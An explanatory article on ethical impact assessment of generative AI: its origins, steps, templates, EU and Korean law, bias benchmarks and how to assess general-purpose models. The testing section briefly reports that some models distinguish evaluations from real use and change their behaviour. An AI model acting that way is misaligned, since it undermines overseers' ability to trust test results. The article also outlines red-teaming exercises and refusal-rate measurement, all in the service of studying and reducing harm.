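# Ethical impact assessment of generative AI models: what it involves and whether it reduces harm before release

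## What is an ethical impact assessment, and how does it differ from testing a model?

An ethical impact assessment is a structured review of a technology's likely harms and benefits to people and society. An organisation carries it out during development so that it can change the technology, or the terms of its release, before anyone is harmed. The method grew out of environmental and privacy review, and since 2021 UNESCO has promoted it for artificial intelligence.

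*Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (2017), a document from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), formally defines an ethical impact assessment as judging a project's ethical impacts in context and then recommending ways to lower the risks and strengthen the benefits, typically after consulting the people with a stake in the outcome. It defines ethical impacts broadly, as those that concern rights and responsibilities, benefits and harms, fairness, well-being or the social good. The document is an agreement among workshop participants, not an official European standard, but it sets out the procedure step by step.

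### Origins

Ethical impact assessment descends from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, which became US law on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of a proposed action before they decide on it. EPA's *What is the National Environmental Policy Act?* gives examples of such actions, including new highways, land management plans and permit applications. By 1999, IAIA, the profession's international association, had set out a common sequence of steps in its *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice*. Assessors screen the proposal to see whether it needs an assessment, settle which issues matter, compare alternatives, predict effects, plan mitigations and submit a report for review. A decision-maker then approves or rejects the project, and monitoring follows.

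Privacy impact assessment matured between about 1995 and 2005. Clarke (2009), in *Privacy impact assessment*, traced it to the environmental impact statement and to the "technology assessment" that an office of the US Congress practised from 1972 to 1995. He wrote that the emphasis moved from writing a statement to carrying out a process because people affected by major projects had grown cynical about environmental statements. Where the law requires only a document, a damaging project can still win approval, because the document may understate problems or officials may give them little weight. Clarke held that a proper privacy assessment runs before or alongside development, considers the interests of the affected population as well as the sponsor's, looks for solutions as well as problems, and involves senior managers. It therefore differs from an audit, which reviews what has already been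 done, and from a compliance check, which only establishes whether a project breaks the law.

Wright (2010) applied the idea to ethics in *A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology*, which offers questions for developers to work through with stakeholders. He grouped them under respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice, with a separate heading for privacy. He preferred questions to rules because a practice that is acceptable in one setting may be wrong in another.

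Wright's first example was Google Buzz, a social network that Google launched in February 2010. Buzz automatically gave each Gmail user a network made up of the people they emailed, without asking whether they wanted one. A list of email contacts can expose a doctor, a lover or a whistle-blower, and Google had to change the product within days. Wright thought an assessment might have spared the company the outcry. He had the benefit of hindsight, but the fault was in the basic design, and someone could have found it without technical testing by asking who might be harmed.

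UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. It is voluntary and asks governments to introduce assessments that identify both the benefits and the risks of AI systems. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) provides a questionnaire, mainly for officials who buy AI systems, though developers can use it too. Some laws require narrower assessments. European and UK data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment, a review of privacy risks, before high-risk processing of personal data. The EU AI Act requires some organisations that use AI to make a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers effects on legally protected rights.

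### The steps, with an example

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. Many are foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. Large language models, which produce text, are the most familiar kind. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the one that puts it to a particular use. The base model is the model on its own, while the deployed system is the product built on it, with an interface, filters and users.

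Suppose a recruitment agency wants to sort job applicants with a chatbot built on another company's language model, and the model stereotypes people by their home region. The agency is the deployer. There is a risk, meaning a possible bad outcome with some likelihood and severity, that good candidates from poorer provinces will be denied interviews. A harm is a bad outcome that has happened, so the first harm occurs when one of these candidates is denied an interview because of the stereotype.

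Assessors begin by describing the system and its purpose. CEN's procedure starts with nine screening questions on matters such as personal data, social equality and misuse, each scored from 1 to 5. The chatbot would raise issues on at least the first two. A project that raises no ethical issues needs no full assessment, though an independent body should check that conclusion. The answers also determine the scale of the assessment. One or two ethically significant uses with a mild risk call for a small, mostly desk-based assessment. Five or more, with at least one serious risk, call for a large one led by a senior researcher or an outside consultant. A foundation model will have more than five such uses almost immediately, so a procedure designed for single research projects does not suit it well.

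The next step is to identify who is affected. Here that includes the agency's staff, the employers it serves and above all the applicants, who may never use the chatbot and so would not be included in an ordinary user trial. Wright wanted the developer to send stakeholders a briefing paper on who will benefit and who might bear the consequences, and then to invite them to a discussion led by a neutral facilitator, with equal access to information and to independent experts. He added that an organisation that intends to proceed regardless of the stakeholders' conclusions should at least say so.

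Assessors look for harms and benefits first in the literature on similar projects, then through methods for anticipating the future, such as expert panels, written scenarios and citizen panels. They often use a risk taxonomy, an ordered list of kinds of harm, to guide both the search and the writing of tests. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends listing benefits and harms as exhaustively as possible and then considering whether the project is worth pursuing, but it gives no explicit guidance on which harms should lead a team to redesign its work.

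CEN asks the team to rank impacts by weighing how important and how likely each one is, and to look for conflicts between values, since fixing one problem often causes another. If the chatbot refuses to discuss regions at all, it stops stereotyping, but it also stops answering harmless questions about local history. CEN's rules of thumb for such conflicts include choosing the action that least compromises a fundamental value and redesigning the situation so that the conflict goes away. Its example of a redesign is a security camera that automatically hides identifying details from the operator. The agency could similarly delete applicants' home regions before the model reads their files, although the name of a school may still reveal the region.

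Deleting that field is a mitigation, a change that lowers a risk. Other mitigations include removing training data, retraining the model, filtering its outputs and restricting who may use it. The developer and the deployer can each make some changes that the other can't, so an assessment by either one may recommend mitigations that the other has to carry out.

After the assessment, someone must decide whether to release the model. IAIA's environmental sequence includes a step for approving or rejecting the proposal, whereas CEN's six steps only have the assessors make recommendations to the project manager. Wright accepted that the technology developer or policy-maker will usually make the final decision, and asked only that anyone who goes against the stakeholders' view explain why. When a company assesses its own model, the recommendations therefore go to the party that stands to gain the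 most from releasing it.

The last step is follow-up. UNESCO treats the assessment as a living document that the project team revisits at regular intervals after deployment. Follow-up is much harder for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use.

### What tests and documentation contribute

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly so that the developer can find faults before users do. For example, a tester might pose as a landlord who wants reasons to reject tenants from one province. A single harmful answer shows that the fault exists, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

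A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items for scoring and comparing models, is better suited to measurement. One existing benchmark is close to the recruitment case. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models two tests covering all 34 provincial-level regions of China. In the first, each model rated the people of every region from 1 to 5 on eight traits, such as trustworthiness and ambition. In the second, it chose between two candidates who were identical except for their region, in nine tasks covering education, work and social life. Each task included every pair of regions in both orders, which makes 34 × 33 × 9 = 10,098 choices per model. A region's score in a task is the share of its comparisons in which the model chose the candidate from that region, and the measure of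 bias is the standard deviation of those scores across the regions. An even-handed model would give each region a score of about 0.5, so the standard deviation would be near zero.

The two tests ranked two of the models in opposite order. Claude Sonnet 5 varied least in its trait ratings, with an average spread of 0.43, but was among the most biased when it had to choose. GLM-5.2 varied most in the ratings, at 0.66, and least in the choices. On the three education tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 had a spread of 0.30, the highest possible, which a model reaches by ranking all 34 regions in a strict order and always picking the higher one. Forced choices do exaggerate bias, since a model that consistently applies even a very slight preference will pick the preferred region every time, and no one lost a real job in the experiment. Even so, an assessor who looked only at the ratings would have warned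 a recruitment agency about the wrong model. To tell which test matters, an assessor needs to know how the model will be used and whom it will affect, and learns this from the ethical impact assessment.

In the study, the models also ranked the regions similarly on traits related to competence, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If the agency switched to another supplier's model to reduce bias, the new model would probably have much the same prejudices.

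Developers usually publish such results in a model card, which gives the model's purpose, training data, test scores and safety features. A card might include the regional scores and advice against using the model in hiring, but a deployer can ignore the advice or never read it.

UNESCO treats testing as part of the assessment. It says developers should broadly test AI systems that pose potential risks to human rights before putting them on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. Good test scores alone are a weak reason for confidence, and they may be getting weaker. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific review, reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

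### From an assessment to less harm

For an assessment to reduce harm, five things have to happen in order.

| Step | In the recruitment example | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessors foresee the risk | They note that the chatbot may mark down applicants from poorer provinces | A dated assessment, from before release, that names the risk |
| 2. Someone with authority decides to act | The agency's director makes deletion of home regions a condition of launch | Minutes, a changed plan or a delayed launch |
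| 3. Staff carry out the mitigation | Engineers delete the field | Inspection of the system, ideally by outsiders |
| 4. The mitigation works | The chatbot's choices no longer follow region | The same test before and after the change |
| 5. Harm in use falls | Fewer good candidates miss interviews because of their origin | Hiring outcomes, set against a suitable comparison |

If any of the five steps fails, the benefit is lost. If, for illustration, each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

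The cynicism that Clarke described concerns the second step, when the project goes ahead unchanged even though the document exists and may even include the problem. For the third step, Wright wanted an audit of how far the organisation had implemented the recommendations. Such an audit can produce an implementation rate, the share of planned mitigations that staff carried out. This rate doesn't measure success, because a developer that completes nine mitigations out of ten scores 90 per cent even if the nine were trivial and the tenth was the one that mattered. The grading scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) goes a little further by giving a team more credit for mitigations it has piloted than for untested ones on a list.

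To test whether a mitigation works, CEN proposes surveying stakeholders before and after the design change. A survey records what people think of the change, so for the chatbot it would make sense to repeat the paired-choice test as well. Much of the evidence on these middle steps is in developers' internal files. The fullest published case, from LG AI Research in South Korea, is the company's own account of its work.

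The fifth step is the hardest to show. For most risks, there is little systematic data on how common or severe AI harms are, and a base model's test scores don't show what a particular agency does with its answers. Even if harm clearly fell, the cause might be a new law, a better model, or a repair that the engineers would have made anyway. An assessment may also work without leaving a record, as when a designer who has sat through one drops a bad idea from the next project. Clarke lists organisational learning as one purpose of a privacy assessment, and the effect may well be real, but an outsider has almost no way to check it.

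## What do the main assessment templates ask, and what does the law require?

Several organisations publish templates for assessing the effects of AI systems. UNESCO's questionnaire is free, detailed and explicitly about ethics, so it is a good guide to the questions an assessor has to answer. Few laws require anyone to complete such a template, and those that do mostly apply to deployers.

### UNESCO's questionnaire

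UNESCO's questionnaire has two parts, and the first consists of scoping questions that the team answers before going into detail. The team describes the system, its aim and its users, and says whether those users can opt out of an output, challenge it or reverse it. It also lists the outside models and data on which the system depends. The team must then justify using AI by saying whether it considered a simpler algorithm or none at all. For the recruitment agency, the alternative might be a standard form and a person to read the answers. The system may not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and a person must make the final decision in matters of life and death or where a decision would be hard to reverse.

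During scoping, the team also names whoever has ultimate authority over the system, reflects on what its members' backgrounds might lead them to overlook, and plans how to consult the people affected. UNESCO tells the team to consider both who most needs the tool and who has the least power to influence its development. In the recruitment case these are different people, since employers want a quick shortlist and applicants have no say in how the agency produces it.

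The second part applies the principles of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation under seven headings: safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public awareness of AI. Among other things, a team has to say whether it has measured the system's power consumption, who can override a decision, how long a complaint will take, and what protection whistle-blowers have. Under public awareness, UNESCO gives the example of a chatbot whose wording implies that it has its own intentions, which may mislead people about what AI is.

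Developers of language models would find some of UNESCO's questions awkward. One is "Could the system be adapted for mass surveillance by other actors?" An honest developer would have to answer yes, because a model that can summarise customer complaints can also summarise intercepted messages. UNESCO then asks about safeguards. A company that runs the model on its own servers could describe its terms of use and account monitoring. A company that releases the weights could point to its licence, but would have little hope of enforcing it against a foreign security service.

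The fairness questions include "To which segment of the population will the AI system be applied?" The recruitment agency could name the jobs and the provinces, but the developer can only reply that almost anyone might use the model or be subject to its output. The developer would already have ticked "General purpose", an option UNESCO provides, as the system's sector and business function. That answer is accurate but leaves the assessor with no particular group to consult.

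The privacy section includes the question "Do people actively consent for the processing of their data by the AI system?" Users have usually accepted some terms of service, but it is debatable whether that amounts to active consent. Most people whose names appear on web pages in the training data have never dealt with the developer. If the developer considers only its users when answering, it leaves out a large share of the people whose data it holds.

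The developer can answer some of the other questions better than any customer, such as how it would notice tampering with the training data, or whether the model performs worse for some groups. It could directly enter results like those from the regional bias test by Di and colleagues.

### How teams record their answers

Under each of the seven headings, the team also fills in one table of benefits and one of harms. It grades each harm by gravity (moderate or minor, serious, critical, or catastrophic) and by likelihood, from low to very high. It records who would suffer, directly or indirectly, and for how long. It also grades how fully a victim could return to their earlier situation, which UNESCO calls remediability.

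Suppose the agency's team grades the risk that a good candidate misses an interview because of their home province. If the candidate soon finds another job, the harm is some stress and extra cost, which UNESCO's examples place at medium remediability. If the same model screens applicants for many employers, the candidate may be out of work for months, and economic loss with lasting effects belongs under low remediability. The grade depends on how many other agencies use the model, which the developer might know but this agency may not.

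In the last columns of the table, the team states how far existing safeguards reduce the harm and what else it will do. It also describes the extreme cases in which it would stop the system immediately, and the cases that would require an investigation, with a time limit for fixing the problem.

UNESCO provides no formula for turning the grades into a decision. It follows the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, which put first the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreparable, so a rare but catastrophic harm takes priority over a frequent minor one. But UNESCO concedes that severity is relative and depends partly on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams", which means two careful teams could follow the rules and still grade the same harm differently.

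UNESCO expects buyers to complete much of the questionnaire with their suppliers' help. A public body that doesn't own the data or yet know what the system will look like can describe its project, justify the use of AI and assign responsibilities. It can send most of the other questions to the companies bidding for the contract and use their answers to choose between them. Suppliers that want the contract have a reason to answer, and the buyer can write promised changes into the agreement. A developer that uses the questionnaire on its own model doesn't face this pressure unless a customer asks to see the result. UNESCO also encourages government bodies to publish the completed assessment.

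### The Latin American pilots

UNESCO and GobLab UAI, a public innovation laboratory at a Chilean university, tried out the questionnaire with institutions in Peru, Paraguay and Colombia. The main source on these trials is a case study that Apolitical, an online network for public servants, produced with help from AI.

In Peru, the government's digital secretariat brought together five public bodies whose systems cover agriculture, energy regulation, environmental certification and education. The participant in Paraguay, a private firm called Excelsis, assessed a generative AI chatbot that it uses for company data. In Colombia, the city of Bogotá assessed Chatico, its chatbot for citizens.

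A team typically completes the questionnaire in one or two sessions of about half a day each. Even if it spent eight hours on the fourteen tables alone, it would have only about 34 minutes for each, and it would have to consult the people affected at another time.

Participants said that the exercise made them examine matters they had not considered before, and several called it transformative. In Bogotá, it raised questions about how citizens' data was handled and how the chatbot was governed. The Paraguayan pilot exposed gaps between the questionnaire and the country's rules. The Peruvian bodies found that the questionnaire needed to accommodate very different kinds of system.

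The teams asked for an interactive online version, plainer language, and separate modules so an institution could focus on the most relevant topics. They also wanted environmental and social indicators. The questionnaire already has a section on sustainability, so they may have wanted something to measure rather than more open questions. UNESCO says it is using these suggestions to revise the tool.

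Apolitical notes that the published record gives no details of what the institutions changed afterwards. The pilots therefore provide some evidence, mostly participants' own opinions, that such a questionnaire helps people notice risks, but almost no evidence about whether anyone acted on the findings.

### Three other templates

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is guidance from two international standards bodies on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and societies. It covers intended uses, foreseeable misuse, benefits and harms. Organisations using it set their own thresholds for sensitive uses and decide who approves the assessment. It supports ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that requires impact assessments. Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to ISO/IEC 42005.

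HUDERIA comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024 to support an international treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first examine each system's context to decide whether it needs closer study. They consult stakeholders, rate each impact by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and write a mitigation plan. The ratings resemble UNESCO's, and both methods draw substantially on work by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre that drafted an early proposal for the Council.

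The table compares these two with UNESCO's questionnaire and the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment.

| Template | Who does it | When | What it covers | Is it published? | Can it block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Public buyers and their suppliers; developers may also use it | From design or purchase onwards, with regular updates | Effects on people, society and the environment | UNESCO encourages public bodies to publish | It has no legal force, but a buyer can refuse the contract |
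| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI | At points in the life cycle that the organisation chooses | Benefits and harms to individuals, groups and societies | The organisation decides | Only under the organisation's own approval rules |
| HUDERIA | Public authorities and companies | Repeatedly through the life cycle | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The method creates no duty to publish | Not by itself, though assessors may advise against a system |
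| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private companies providing public services, and some lenders and insurers | Before first use, with updates; compulsory from December 2027 | Risks to the rights of people affected by a particular use | The deployer notifies an authority; public authorities also register a summary | No, the deployer needs no approval |

None of the four lets an outsider block the release of a general model, and the most an outsider can do is decline to buy it.

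A team may need to assess both ethics and legal rights. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, offers a way to do this for research projects seeking EU funding. The European Commission's research ethics staff coordinated the note, published in May, but it states that it isn't official EU guidance. Mantelero judges whether an AI project is acceptable by testing separately whether it fits the ethical values of the communities where people will use it and whether it respects the rights of the individuals it affects.

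One of his examples is a companion robot for schoolchildren. The robot may affect the right to education and freedom of thought and religion, which a lawyer can look up. It may also pass on values that local families don't share, which someone would have to ask them about. The recruitment chatbot shows why a team might want both tests. In some countries, discrimination law may not list a person's home province among the forbidden grounds, so a purely legal review could miss the stereotype. A team that weighs only overall benefits might also accept a breach of someone's rights because many others gain.

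Mantelero provides separate questionnaires for researchers and reviewers, so that someone outside the project checks the researchers' answers. But the note warns that reviewers may reach different conclusions about very similar projects.

### What the EU requires of deployers

Of the four templates, only the fundamental rights impact assessment is compulsory under EU law, and as of December 2026 that duty has not begun. The duty, in Article 27 of the AI Act, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. This includes Article 27, which is in Section 3 according to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page, *Article 27*. For systems that count as high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, the new date is 2 December 2027. The amendment appeared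 in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original start date, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' notice, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

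When the Article 27 duty begins, it will cover only some of the organisations that use high-risk AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, will have to assess most kinds of high-risk system before using them. So will any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public employment office with a recruitment chatbot would therefore have to assess its effect on applicants' rights beforehand, but an ordinary private recruitment agency with the same chatbot would not. The agency would still have to put a competent person in charge of the system, tell applicants about it and suspend it if it appeared to be dangerous.

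Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. The deployer must also identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, its arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to a supervisory authority, using a template from the EU's AI Office. It doesn't have to consult the people affected, weigh benefits or wait for the authority's consent.

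The 2026 amendment also lets the deployer reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. This saves work, though a privacy review may barely cover unfair rejection. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market). A developer's voluntary ethical impact assessment could therefore help its customers meet their legal duties.

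If a system is already on the market when the rules take effect, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

National governments may be able to require more than the AI Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a law article, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, but that the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers of high-risk systems. If that is right, a government could require its own welfare office to do a stricter assessment before adopting a system, but couldn't require the same of the system's provider.

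### What the EU requires of developers

A different chapter of the Act covers makers of general-purpose models. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, and the omnibus did not postpone it. Its basic duties concern documentation, copyright and information for companies that build on the model. Only Article 55 requires a risk assessment, and it covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public safety or fundamental rights.

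The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. However many recruitment agencies used the model, Article 55 would apply only if the Commission designated it as having systemic risk.

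Above the threshold, the developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 provides the detail. Signatories always examine four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also consider other risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, but assess in depth only those they identify as systemic, which could easily exclude a model's bias against applicants from one province.

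Under the Code, a signatory may release a model only if it meets criteria for acceptable risk, but the signatory sets those criteria and judges whether the model meets them. The signatory reports its reasoning to the AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Signing the Code doesn't settle whether a developer has complied with the Act. The European Parliament explains that only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

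EU law goes further for one group of harms. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as any system where such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. Releasing a system can therefore be illegal if the provider fails to anticipate misuse. A provider can hardly know what is foreseeable without looking for it before release, although the law doesn't explicitly require an impact assessment.

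Under the rules that start in December 2027, a company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. So a line in the terms of use could deprive the new provider of the information it most needs. A separate paragraph of the law, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

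### What South Korea requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services using it. Its list of "high-impact" uses includes hiring, loan decisions and health care. Before offering a product or service that uses high-impact AI, a company must "endeavour" to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. The Act sets no fine for failing to do so, but government bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed. The pressure to do an assessment therefore comes mainly from buyers, as it does with UNESCO's questionnaire.

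The Korean provision would therefore cover a private agency selling an AI-based recruitment service, but the EU's would not. The Korean duty is wider than the EU's and much weaker. It also depends on how the AI is used, so it applies to the developer of a general model only if that developer itself offers a high-impact product or service.

Developers of very large models have a firmer duty. Whatever the model's use, they must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout its life cycle and submit the results to the science ministry. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's figure. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need about eleven times as much training computation to reach it.

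Companies have much freedom in how they assess risk. KT, a Korean telecommunications company, says it considered the Basic Act when it designed the method in its *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025). The company lists eleven kinds of risk, including hate, privacy, weapons and a model's claims to have feelings. Assessors rate the severity of each response from 0 to 3, and KT reports the share that score 0. It also measures how often the model answers harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

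KT's severity grade describes a model's response, whereas UNESCO's gravity grade describes what happens to a person. A polite, well-argued recommendation to interview someone else could score 0 under KT's method even if it kept an applicant from getting the job. KT's scores are easier to repeat and compare, but they can't replace an assessment of how a particular use affects people's rights.

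## How can a model with no fixed use be assessed?

Whether an output is harmful depends on who receives it and why. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), by the non-profit consultancy BSR, gives the example of "I will kill you", which a novelist may want a chatbot to write as dialogue but a tutoring app for children should never produce. Training the model to refuse the phrase everywhere makes it worse for fiction, while allowing it leaves whoever builds the tutoring app to deal with the problem. When releasing the model, the developer usually doesn't know whether anyone will use it to build a fiction-writing tool or a tutoring app.

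*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why older AI systems, which each had one task, were easier to assess than general-purpose models. To check a system that predicts loan defaults, evaluators set aside some past loans, let the system predict the outcomes and count its mistakes. They know what to measure and what kind of input to expect, and someone else can repeat the test. A language model learns to predict missing text, but users rarely want it for that, so evaluators test general abilities and biases, often with multiple-choice questions that bear little resemblance to real work. Customers then change the model's behaviour with instructions or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data).

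Wang and colleagues conclude that studying a foundation model in isolation is not an adequate way to find concrete harms, and that regulators should mostly target how models are used. They criticise S.B. 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review, similarly describes an "evaluation gap", where benchmark results alone don't reliably predict a model's real-world risks.

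These are good reasons not to rely on a model-level assessment alone, but they don't justify skipping it, because the developer makes choices, above all about training data, that no deployer can reverse. Wang and colleagues accept this and say that developers should not escape responsibility for what happens downstream.

### Separating the model from its setting

One approach is to assess before release whatever doesn't depend on how the model is used, and leave the rest until there is a setting to study. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) presents a framework for this, with seven categories for the base system, which includes the model and components such as its training data. To develop the framework, Solaiman and colleagues held two workshops with thirty experts, invited thirty more researchers to a conference session, and spent a year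 reviewing existing tests.

| Base-system category | What a developer can examine | A weakness of such checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Whether the model links groups with demeaning traits | Relevant groups differ between cultures, and most tests focus on US and UN lists |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Hateful, violent or sexual output | Automatic scoring tools flag harmless mentions of some groups and miss coded insults |
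| Disparate performance | Accuracy by language, dialect or group | Small groups provide too little data for precise results |
| Environmental costs | Energy use and emissions | Experts disagree about what to count |
| Privacy and data protection | Whether the model repeats personal data it was trained on | Confirming a leak may require access to the private data |
| Financial costs | Spending on computing, data and staff | Some labour costs are indirect or hidden |
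| Data and content moderation labour | Pay, conditions and psychological support | Companies outsource the work and document little of it |

Another five categories cover people and society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Effects on society can stem from properties of the base system. For example, a model may be biased against people from one province, but whether that bias excludes them from good jobs depends on who uses the model to hire.

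The framework gives developers plenty to assess before release without guessing how a model will be used. Its main weakness is that some categories can be only partly tested without knowing the use. Solaiman and colleagues say that tests without context give only narrow insights, and bias is a clear example. In the study by Di and colleagues, the model whose trait ratings varied least by region was among the most biased when the task required a choice.

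Developers also leave much of this work undone, or at least unpublished. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published later, mostly by outsiders, on the seven categories. Scores ran from 0, for no mention of an evaluation, to 3, for a detailed account. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. These averages overstate the difference, because the researchers found the outsiders' papers by searching for evaluations in each category, whereas a developer scored zero for any category it left out. But outsiders can't supply everything that developers omit, because only the developer can say with authority where its data came from or how it treated the people who labelled it. Just 8% of developers' reports mentioned this labour.

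Reporting on bias and environmental impact had also become less frequent and less detailed. Meta described its bias evaluations well for its early models, but only vaguely for the latest one in the study. The scores measure disclosure, so a developer with a low score may have run tests without publishing them. But one developer's representative said in an interview that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

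### Dividing the work among companies

BSR divides the questions among the organisations that can answer them. It identifies five groups in what it calls the value chain: suppliers of data, developers of foundation models, downstream developers who build products on those models, deployers who offer the products to users, and the users themselves. For each group, BSR lists its main activities and how its decisions or omissions could lead to harm.

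One of BSR's fictional examples is an app that summarises video calls. A laboratory trains the model on a supplier's data, a software company builds the app, and a pharmaceutical company buys it for its staff. Suppose the summaries garble the words of employees with a certain accent. Each of the four could have caught a different part of the problem. The data supplier may have provided too few recordings of that accent, and the laboratory and the software company may both have failed to test for it. The pharmaceutical company may have made matters worse by using the summaries in performance reviews.

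BSR then uses the UN's principles on business and human rights to decide what each company should do. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help remedy it. A company linked to the harm only through a business relationship should use its influence over those responsible. To stop a chatbot producing hate speech, the app's maker may have to update its filters, the model's developer may have to fine-tune the model again, and the data supplier may have to clean its data.

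This division is sensible in theory, but it depends on companies talking to each other. BSR points out that, beyond the sale, a laboratory has no commercial need to deal with the companies that build on its model, and those companies have no commercial need to deal with deployers. Deployers know most about how the model is used, but many are small and lack the skills to assess that use, and some won't spend money on safety because they consider it the developer's job. BSR suggests a single point of contact to coordinate any remedy, so that victims aren't sent from one company to the next.

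BSR's assessment is also too broad to replace an assessment of a particular model. It covers so many products that BSR found estimates of likelihood less informative than they would be for one product. It also draws partly on BSR's unpublished assessments, which outsiders can't check. BSR's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

### Assessing a sample of uses

Assessors can also choose a few likely uses and examine the model as if it were a product built for each one. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a red-teaming exercise from autumn 2024, organised with a pilot programme of NIST, the US standards agency. Participants tried to make three language models give harmful food advice as meal planners, produce false or nonsensical itineraries as travel advisers, and reveal spoilers as film and television guides. Choosing a use gives testers something definite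 to check, such as whether a recommended train exists.

Thinking about uses may also help people notice who could be harmed. *Farsight* (2024) presents a tool that suggests possible uses of an AI application, then the people each use would affect, then harms to those people. In a study, 42 participants listed harms before and after using such tools. Those who used Farsight gave more attention to people affected indirectly and to harms that lead to other harms. A simpler version, which named only one directly affected group per use, had a weaker effect. The experiment shows that the order of the questions and the tool's suggestions together changed what people considered, but not whether their lists were more accurate.

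A small sample will miss most uses. If 1% of a model's conversations concern a dangerous use, a random sample of three will miss it 97% of the time (0.99³ ≈ 0.97). Assessors would need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of including it at least once. They therefore have to choose uses deliberately, looking for severe harms and for different kinds of victim. That lets a developer choose flattering examples, such as film spoilers, which are easy to test but rarely cause serious harm.

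Records of actual use can make the choice less arbitrary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a model that could serve almost any field will be used more narrowly in practice. Developers could look at how people used their previous model, and companies that host models could publish counts of downloads or queries. So far, little of this information is public. In a 2024 index of developers' transparency, the average score for disclosing downstream impact was 15%.

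The three approaches work better together. A developer can check the base system independently of any particular use, study a few uses closely, and give deployers a list of the questions it couldn't answer.

### When to assess, and what can still change

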